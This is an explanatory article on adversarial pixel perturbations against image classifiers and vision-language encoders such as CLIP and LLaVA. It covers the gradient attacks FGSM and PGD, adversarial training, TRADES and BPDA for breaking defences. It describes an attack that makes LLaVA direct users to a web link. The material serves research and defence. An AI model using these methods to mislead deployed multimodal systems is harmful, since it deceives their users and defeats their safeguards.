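# Imperceptible pixel perturbations and adversarial training of image encoders

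## How a change too small to see misleads an image encoder

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. In an image it can be a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels that a person would probably miss. Researchers have known since 2013 that these changes can fool ordinary networks that sort photographs into categories. They now also affect chatbots that accept pictures, because most of them use the same kind of network to turn a picture into numbers. The main defence is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that an attack has already altered.

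### From pixels to words

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. Each number usually has eight bits, which gives 256 levels from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Programs usually divide these values by 255, so they lie between 0 and 1 and the smallest step is 1/255. A 224 × 224 image, a common input size, is then a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

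An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image's long list of pixel values into a much shorter list, called an embedding. It is trained so that images with similar content have embeddings that are close together. A classifier or language model that comes after the encoder receives only the embedding, not the pixels.

OpenAI's CLIP is among the most widely reused encoders. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings have the same number of entries. The researchers trained it on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet. At each training step, they adjusted both encoders on 32,768 pairs to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lower it between each image and the other captions. Cosine similarity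 is the dot product of two embeddings after each has been scaled to length 1. It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The result doubles as a classifier. The user writes a short sentence for every class, by default "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP's text encoder embeds each one. If φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and tₖ the sentence for class k, then

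predicted class = the k with the highest cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

This is zero-shot classification, meaning that the model isn't trained on the dataset it classifies. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues note that the last stage is a linear classifier. The text encoder supplies the weights, and each class's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the scaled image embedding. To make CLIP label a cat as a dog, an attacker only has to move the image's embedding away from that of the cat sentence and towards that of the dog sentence.

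A vision-language model puts a language model behind the encoder. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA out of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder and Vicuna, an openly available chatbot. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, a token embedding. The encoder outputs a grid of feature vectors Z, one for each small patch of the picture, and a trained matrix W converts them to the size that Vicuna uses for words:

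H = W · Z

Vicuna receives these "visual tokens" together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, on 595,000 captioned images, then trained W and Vicuna together on conversations about pictures. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen throughout. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the later LLaVA-1.5 replaces the single matrix with a two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. The overall design is the same.

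This design creates a security risk. The language model receives only the encoder's output, so a perturbation that changes that output corrupts everything downstream. Because developers reuse CLIP unchanged, an attacker can download the same encoder that many different systems use.

### Budgets, norms and what people notice

To compare attacks, researchers fix a budget, ε, which is the most that any single value in the image may change. At ε = 4/255, a mid-grey value of 128 may become anything from 124 to 132. At 8/255 the range is 120 to 136, and at 16/255 it is 112 to 144.

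The measure behind this rule is the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity"), the largest single change in the list. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Moving all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.016 and an ℓ2 size of about 6.1. Switching a single value from 0 to full brightness gives 1 on both measures, which makes it about 64 times larger than the first change in ℓ∞ but about six times smaller in ℓ2.

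At 4/255, most people glancing at a photograph would see nothing wrong, or at most slight camera noise. At 8/255, a careful viewer can often find a fine coloured grain, and at 16/255 the grain is easy to see in many pictures. People notice changes more easily in flat areas than in textured ones, and more easily in red and green than in blue, according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025).

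Papers routinely call changes this small "imperceptible" by convention. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, reviewed 32 papers on attacks and found that 27 measured perturbations by pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that such norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

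Tests on people have had mixed results. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and perturbed images side by side and rated the difference as 1 (not visible), 2 (visible but not annoying) or 3 (annoying). Average ratings stayed below 2 for budgets up to 8/255 and rose above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged 50 bird photographs. They did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but spotted the perturbed images more often than not at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. Detection rates were lower in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), where participants who knew to look for perturbations flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

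The last two studies used different pictures and attacks, and they prepared participants differently. The bird-photograph participants first saw a clean and a heavily perturbed example, and then several versions of the same picture. The attack alone can make a large difference. In a second part of the 2026 study, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that seemed most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and only about 30% of those from each of two others. Since all 40 images were perturbed, these figures rank the attacks and do not measure detection, but they show that images with the same ε can differ greatly in how perturbed they look.

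Sen and colleagues tested the idea of a visibility threshold more directly. Participants used arrow keys to strengthen a pattern on a photograph until they could just notice it. On a picture of a cat, the median participant noticed a change to a large central square at 12 brightness levels, but a change to a small central rectangle only at 35, so no single ℓ∞ threshold fits both. A single threshold fails in other pixel norms too. Changing the red values of 288 pixels by the same amount gives the same size in every pixel norm, wherever the pixels are, but the change became noticeable at a median of 37 levels when the pixels lay around the cat's eyes and 62 when they were scattered at random.

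A pixel norm can overstate or understate how much a change affects what people see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that a slight rotation is almost invisible to people yet large in any pixel norm. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that some images perturbed at 8/255 mislead people as well. Researchers still use a pixel budget because it is simple and lets them test two defences under the same rule. It is best understood as a limit on how much an attacker may change the pixel values, which is only loosely related to what people can see.

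### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change r, by ℓ2 norm, that would make the network assign that label to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They could not solve this exactly for a deep network, so they used an approximate numerical optimiser, which succeeded on every image they tried. They made AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich" with an average distortion of 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two brightness levels.

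Random noise was far less effective than computed perturbations. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable to people, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Computed perturbations with roughly one-sixteenth of that spread reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations also carried over between networks. Those computed on one small network made another misclassify 20.3% of the digits, while somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors.

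Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets in the space of images, hard to find by chance. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that networks are vulnerable to these examples because they behave too much like linear models.

A linear model computes a score by multiplying every input value by a weight and adding up the products: score = w · x. Add a perturbation η and the score changes by w · η. If no entry of η may exceed ε, the attacker's best choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and to lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each product then pushes the same way, and the score moves by

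ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The budget does not grow with the size of the image. The shift in the score does.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all weights have the same size m. For the 224 × 224 colour image with ε = 4/255, the aligned perturbation then moves the score by 4/255 × 150,528 × m, or about 2,361m. If each change is still 4/255 but its direction is chosen by coin toss, most of the products cancel, and the typical shift (its standard deviation) is only ε · m · √n, or about 6.1m. Both patterns change every value by exactly 4 levels, but the aligned one is √150,528 ≈ 388 times as effective because its changes line up with the weights. If the weights instead follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio drops to about 310. The ratio doesn't depend on ε, so it is the same at 1/255 as at 16/255.

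Deep networks are not linear overall, but their designers build them from parts that are linear over long stretches because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues offered evidence that this is enough to make the networks vulnerable to small perturbations. When they increased ε along a fixed direction, a digit classifier's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers filled a broad continuous range rather than rare pockets. Linearity also helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often works on another. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a direction that misleads one tends to mislead others. On images that both a deep network and a simple linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was only 54.3% for the deep network and a radial-basis-function network, which does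 not behave linearly, on images that both of those got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every mistake, or even every mistake that networks share.

### Computing the perturbation

For a deep network the attacker has no single list of weights to align with, but the gradient does the same job. The loss L is the number that training drives down, and it is high when the network's output is wrong. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives for each of the 150,528 values how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Anyone who has the network can compute it in one backward pass. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

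x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. This perturbation is exactly optimal for a linear two-class model. A change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image altered how GoogLeNet, a strong classifier at the time, classified a photograph of a panda.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so one long stride can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who also trained networks on the resulting images, write the update as

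xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection. If a step moves any pixel value more than ε from its original, Π sets it back to the edge of the budget. Attackers usually start from a random point inside the budget and may repeat the run from several such points. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Ten such steps in one direction would move a value by 20/255, so the projection is needed to keep it within the budget.

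A toy model with two pixels makes the procedure concrete. Let the pixels start at 100 and 150, and let u and v be the changes to them, in brightness levels. Suppose that the model's margin, its score for the correct class minus its score for the only other class, is

margin = 15 − 2u − 5v + uv

The answer is right as long as the margin is positive. The attacker's loss is the negative of the margin, and the gradient of this loss is (2 − v, 5 − u). The budget is 4 levels and the PGD step is 3. For simplicity, PGD starts from the clean image.

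| Move | Gradient before the move | Pixels after the step | Pixels after projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | – | (100, 150) | – | 15 |
| One-step attack, full budget | (2, 5) | (104, 154) | (104, 154) | 3 |
| PGD, step 1 | (2, 5) | (103, 153) | (103, 153) | 3 |
| PGD, step 2 | (−1, 2) | (100, 156) | (100, 154) | −5 |

The one-step attack raises both pixels by 4, but the margin is still positive at 3, so the attack fails. PGD's first step also raises both pixels, but the gradient for the first pixel then changes sign, so the second step lowers that pixel. The second step also raises the second pixel to 156, six levels above its start, and the projection lowers it to 154 to stay within the budget of 4. The margin is now negative, and the model gives the wrong answer. Two more steps would reach (96, 154), where the margin is −13, the lowest this budget allows.

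### What the attacker wants and knows

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct answer and succeeds with any wrong one. A targeted attack needs one particular answer, so it lowers the loss for that answer instead. With a vision-language model, the target can be a whole sentence. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) perturbed a photograph of a busy street at 4/255, and LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder responded by telling the user to visit a web link.

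What the attacker knows matters as much as what they aim to do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that defences are usually tested in this setting because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure. In a transfer attack, the target's weights are hidden, so the attacker computes the perturbation on another model and relies on the carry-over between models that Szegedy and colleagues found. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) present *RAID*, a collection of transferable attacks for testing detectors of AI-generated images. They warn that a detector that fails such a test is not robust, but one that passes may still fall to an attack computed on the detector itself.

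An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. If the defence blurs each image before encoding it, an adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the blur. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, since an attacker who has all the weights can still run a standard version of PGD that the defence happens to disrupt.

Clean accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy is always provisional, because another attack might succeed on images where the first one failed. Adding attacks can therefore lower the figure but not raise it. *MixTrain* (2018) uses the more accurate term "estimated robust accuracy".

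For undefended models, the estimate hardly matters because so little accuracy remains. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* reports results for an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Its accuracy fell from 91.67% on clean images to 39.15% at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and 0.04% at 4/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

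LLaVA-1.5 with the ordinary CLIP encoder did no better when Schlarmann and colleagues tested it. Its captions for clean everyday photographs scored 115.5 on CIDEr, a measure of how well a caption matches human ones. The score fell to 4.0 with perturbations of 2/255 and 3.1 with perturbations of 4/255. On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, accuracy fell from 74.5% on clean images to 2.9% at 2/255 and zero at 4/255.

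## The 2017 MIT experiments that trained networks on attacked images

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on attacked images in 2014, but they used their one-step attack, and networks trained that way had almost no defence against multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues, all then at MIT, defined what a robust network should achieve and trained networks towards that goal using PGD, a multi-step attack. Later defences, including those for CLIP, build on their method.

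### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker change each image first:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, here every δ with no entry larger than ε in magnitude. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation in S can fool the network on that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

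Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for it. One training step then runs as follows, with the settings for CIFAR-10:

1. Draw a batch of images and their correct labels.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget of 8/255.
3. Run seven PGD steps of 2/255 against the current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
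5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

New attacks are then computed for the next batch using the updated weights. The clean images serve only as starting points for the attack. Each PGD step adds a forward and a backward pass, so training takes several times as much computation.

The gradient in step 4 treats the worst perturbation as fixed, even though it changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies this. If δ* is the single worst perturbation for the current weights, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. A simple example is the loss L = θδ − δ²/2, with one weight θ and one perturbation δ. At θ = 3 the worst δ is 3, and the slope of L in θ, with δ held at 3, is 3. The worst-case loss is θ²/2, and its slope at θ = 3 is also 3. If the attack stopped at δ = −1, it would give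 a slope of −1 instead, so training would increase θ and raise the worst-case loss.

The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but real training has neither. Common network components such as the ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero) have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The second gap is more serious because PGD finds only a local peak of the loss. An update at that peak still lowers the loss on that attacked image, but the theorem no longer guarantees a lower loss on the worst possible attack. As practical evidence, they report that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

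### What 100,000 restarts found

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst-case perturbation, and how much that matters depends on how close it comes. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the final losses fell within a narrow range with no outliers, though they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks. The loss peaks were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, so different runs found different perturbations of about the same strength.

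From this, the researchers conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any first-order attack, one that relies only on gradients. But they acknowledged that the 100,000 runs, which all used the same method, could not rule out rare, higher peaks that gradients do not lead to. The 2017 abstract describes a guarantee against "any adversary", which Mądry and colleagues narrowed to "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the abstract they published at the ICLR conference in 2018.

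### Results on digits and small photographs

MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attacks on it could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 30% of full brightness, which is easy to see. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack. The same network trained against 40-step projected gradient descent (PGD) scored 98.8% on clean digits and 93.2% under one 40-step PGD run. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% in the hardest test, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

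Part of this success is specific to MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter only rescales the image and sets every pixel below some threshold to zero. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so thresholding removes much of the perturbation and leaves the digit intact. This does not work for photographs because they contain many mid-tones.

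On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8/255. The researchers trained a standard ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide, each in three ways:

| Network | Trained on | Clean accuracy | Under one-step attack | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | One-step attacks | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD attacks | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
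| Wide | Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD attacks | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, which Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory". The network did better against transfer attacks, scoring 64.2% on PGD images computed on a separately trained robust copy and 86.0% on those computed on an ordinary copy. According to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), other groups had raised robust accuracy at this budget from the MIT network's 44% to 71% by 2023.

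Network size mattered more than it does in ordinary training. The smallest MNIST network learned to classify clean digits, but under PGD training it gave the same answer for every image. The reason is geometric. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, and a small network may be unable to represent the more complicated boundary needed to separate the boxes. Xie and Yuille (2019) found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that robustness on ImageNet kept improving up to a ResNet with 638 layers, at depths where extra layers hardly help ordinary accuracy.

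### Why one-step training failed

In the table, the networks trained on one-step attacks did better on images attacked this way than on clean ones, but got every image wrong under PGD. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had found both problems on ImageNet. They trained Inception v3, a large classifier, on batches with a one-step perturbation on half the images. When they used the fast gradient sign method for both training and testing, accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images attacked at 8/255.

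The attack was clearly flawed, since it helped the network it was meant to fool. Kurakin and colleagues called the cause label leaking. The attack computes each perturbation from the correct label in one simple, predictable step, so the network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they switched to an attack that never uses the correct label and instead pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely.

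A network trained on the new one-step attack kept 73.9% accuracy against the same attack at 16/255, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network, and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. But its accuracy fell to 1.5% against a multi-step version of the attack, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%.

Mądry and colleagues explain that a one-step attack produces a very restricted set of images, which the network can overfit. It learns to classify the one point the attack reaches correctly but may stay wrong everywhere else in the budget. In the earlier two-pixel example, training on the one-step image would reveal little error, because the network still classifies that image correctly even though it gets other points in the budget wrong. The problem fades with small budgets, because the loss is nearly linear over such short distances and the one-step attack lands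 close to where PGD does.

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on multi-step attacks, without any benefit. They suspected that their models were too small. Another possible reason is that they mixed clean and attacked images in each batch. Xie and Yuille tested the effect of mixing on ImageNet, using a 2,000-step attack at 16/255 that aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is easier to resist than an untargeted attack. A network trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images reached 20.9% accuracy under this attack, compared with 39.2% for one trained on attacked images alone. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs using averages taken over the whole batch. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so the combined averages don't fit either group well. When the network kept separate averages for each, mixed training reached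 38.3%.

### Lower accuracy on clean images

PGD training lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a loss may be unavoidable, and they prove that it is unavoidable in a classification task they constructed.

In this task the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Many weak features, d in total, each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on ηy, where η is tiny. Each weak feature is almost useless alone. But if d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 around 0.03y, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time. If an attacker can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, they can move the centre of all the weak features to −0.03y, and the same classifier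 is wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. If p is the reliability of the strong feature, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ implies robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p)

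Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation. With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) can reach at most 19%. More data would not raise this limit, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the task itself.

It is an open question whether photographs are like this. People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier can do both on real images. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile cues that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may still get some of their accuracy from such cues, and would lose it when robust training removes them. The theorem shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, but it does not establish how much of the 7.9 points is unavoidable.

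Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a dial. They split the robust error into the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) ]

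f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the answer under attack, whether or not the original answer was correct, which pushes decision boundaries away from the images. *SORA* (2026) uses β = 6, which Zhang and colleagues recommend for CIFAR-10. The PGD inside TRADES must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image both the divergence and its gradient are zero.

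With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On the larger network that Mądry and colleagues had used, with β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD and 84.9% on clean images, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for the MIT network in the same test.

### Robust overfitting and the need for data

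Much of that gain depended on when training stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks get worse on new attacked images if they train too long, whereas ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on new images or at least get no worse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, soon after the first scheduled cut in the size of the weight updates. It then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images continued to fall. On ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%.

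Plain PGD training peaked at 56.8%, matching the TRADES result under the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, it also fell, to 49.4%. They conclude that early stopping could match almost all the gains reported for newer methods over plain PGD training. Their best figures are somewhat too high for every method because they chose the stopping point using the test images, whereas a fair procedure would use a separate set.

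Larger networks still overfitted. Standard remedies, such as penalties on large weights or blending pairs of training images, did no better than early stopping. Only adding extra unlabelled images produced better networks, and it did so only at some points in training, with erratic results. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that sufficiently large networks can fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones, if the data are good and the classes well separated. The proof shows only that such networks exist, and Rice and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training doesn't find them.

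The exception for extra images fits an earlier theoretical result. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied a simple model of data with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. They proved that even here, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm or type of network. According to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a fixed number of examples is enough for good clean accuracy in this model, while equally good robust accuracy takes a number that grows with √d, where d is the number of input values. If images followed this rule, moving from CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224 would multiply the data needed for robust accuracy by seven.

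The trade-off can reverse when there is very little training data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small samples of MNIST, because the attacked images acted as additional training examples. The benefit shrank as they added data, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate on clean images than the ordinary ones.

### Outside the trained budget

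The min-max objective covers only the perturbations in S. The MNIST network stayed accurate against perturbations up to 0.3, the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that. Kurakin and colleagues found similarly that one-step training with a single fixed ε made networks robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each image. No training can help if every pixel may change by more than 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey.

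Robustness in one norm also guarantees little in another, since an ℓ2 attacker may change a few pixels by far more than the ℓ∞ limit. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network resisted large ℓ2 perturbations, but they measured this with PGD, which may have missed attacks because of the network's thresholding filters. Below its threshold, such a filter outputs zero and has a zero gradient, so PGD has no gradient to follow for those pixels. S does not include rotations or shifts of the image.

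### Fragile features, bugs or crowding

The MIT experiments showed that a network can learn to resist perturbations, but didn't explain why ordinary networks don't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, some of whom were on the earlier MIT team, argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary networks are responding to real information. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from the image, scaled to average zero. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the allowed perturbation δ that minimizes y · f(x + δ) for each image. They claim that many features are useful but fragile, meaning that they predict the label in ordinary images but a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so networks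 learn fragile features along with the rest.

They tested this by building new training sets from CIFAR-10. To make one set, they started with an unrelated image for each training image and adjusted its pixels until its internal features in an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. This keeps the features that the robust network uses and scrambles the others. A classifier trained on this set in the ordinary way, without attacks, was accurate on normal test images and fairly robust. When they repeated the process with an ordinary network as the source, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

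For the other training set, the researchers perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, a picture of a dog labelled "cat" in this way just looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained only on these images still classified normal, correctly labelled test images well. Only the perturbations connected the images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats. This may also explain why attacks transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile features.

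*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) responded with adversarial perturbations that mislead a network but contain nothing that helps a new network classify real images. This shows that some perturbations exploit plain errors. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample and say that their findings do not exclude other causes. They argue that as long as useful fragile features exist, networks will learn them unless training discourages it. The mislabelled images are good evidence for that weaker claim, but they don't show what share of a typical attack works through fragile features.

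Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles, so each feature slightly activates others. Few features are active at once on normal images, so this interference is small. An attacker can change many features slightly so that they all push the same target, and the small effects add up, as many small pixel changes do in a linear model.

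Gorton and Lewis's main evidence comes from toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in real networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into separate features, on ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if those contained less superposition. This evidence is indirect, and it covers only the effect of robustness on superposition, because they had no way to vary superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed.

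On this view, the mislabelled images work because the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in their own right. The account also suggests a different reason for the loss of clean accuracy, which Tsipras and colleagues attribute to a conflict in the data that no network can escape. If the cause is crowding, robust training uses up capacity, and a larger network should recover some of the accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of 2017, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 points in the standard network and 7.9 in the wide one. That fits the crowding account but doesn't refute the other, because a small network may fall well short of the best trade-off the data allow.

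## Published defences that failed when the attack was adapted to them

Adversarial training multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers clean accuracy, so researchers have published hundreds of alternatives. Some clean the image before classifying it, some change the image or the network at random, and some try to detect altered images. Many were published with high robust accuracy, but few kept it against attacks designed specifically for them.

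### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the defences that the ICLR conference accepted that year. They left out two that came with mathematical proofs and one that made no claim about white-box attacks, then tested the other nine under the perturbation budgets their inventors had chosen. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, which gave an attacker no useful direction, although perturbations that fooled the network still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the seventh partially.

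The two defences that withstood the adapted attacks were both forms of adversarial training. The method developed by Mądry and colleagues at MIT kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. A variant that also trains on adversarial images generated using an earlier network kept 15% under perturbations about half that size, close to the 16% its inventors had measured.

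### How rounding hides a weakness

The two-pixel model from the first section shows how a defence can remove the gradient without removing the weakness. Its pixels start at 100 and 150, its margin is 15 − 2u − 5v + uv, and the budget is 4 levels. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest even number before the model receives it. The rounded value then changes only in jumps. If the first pixel moves from 100 to 100.5, the rounded value is still 100 and the margin is still 15. The slope is zero for both pixels, so PGD stays at the clean image if it starts there, and the model appears robust.

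But the image (96, 154) is still within the budget. Both values are even, so rounding doesn't change them, and the margin is still −13. The error remains, although the defence prevents the test from finding it.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and keep it when checking the model's answer. The gradient at the clean image is then (2, 5), the same as for the undefended model, and two steps of 2 levels are enough to make the margin negative. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but replaces the step that has no useful gradient with a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient.

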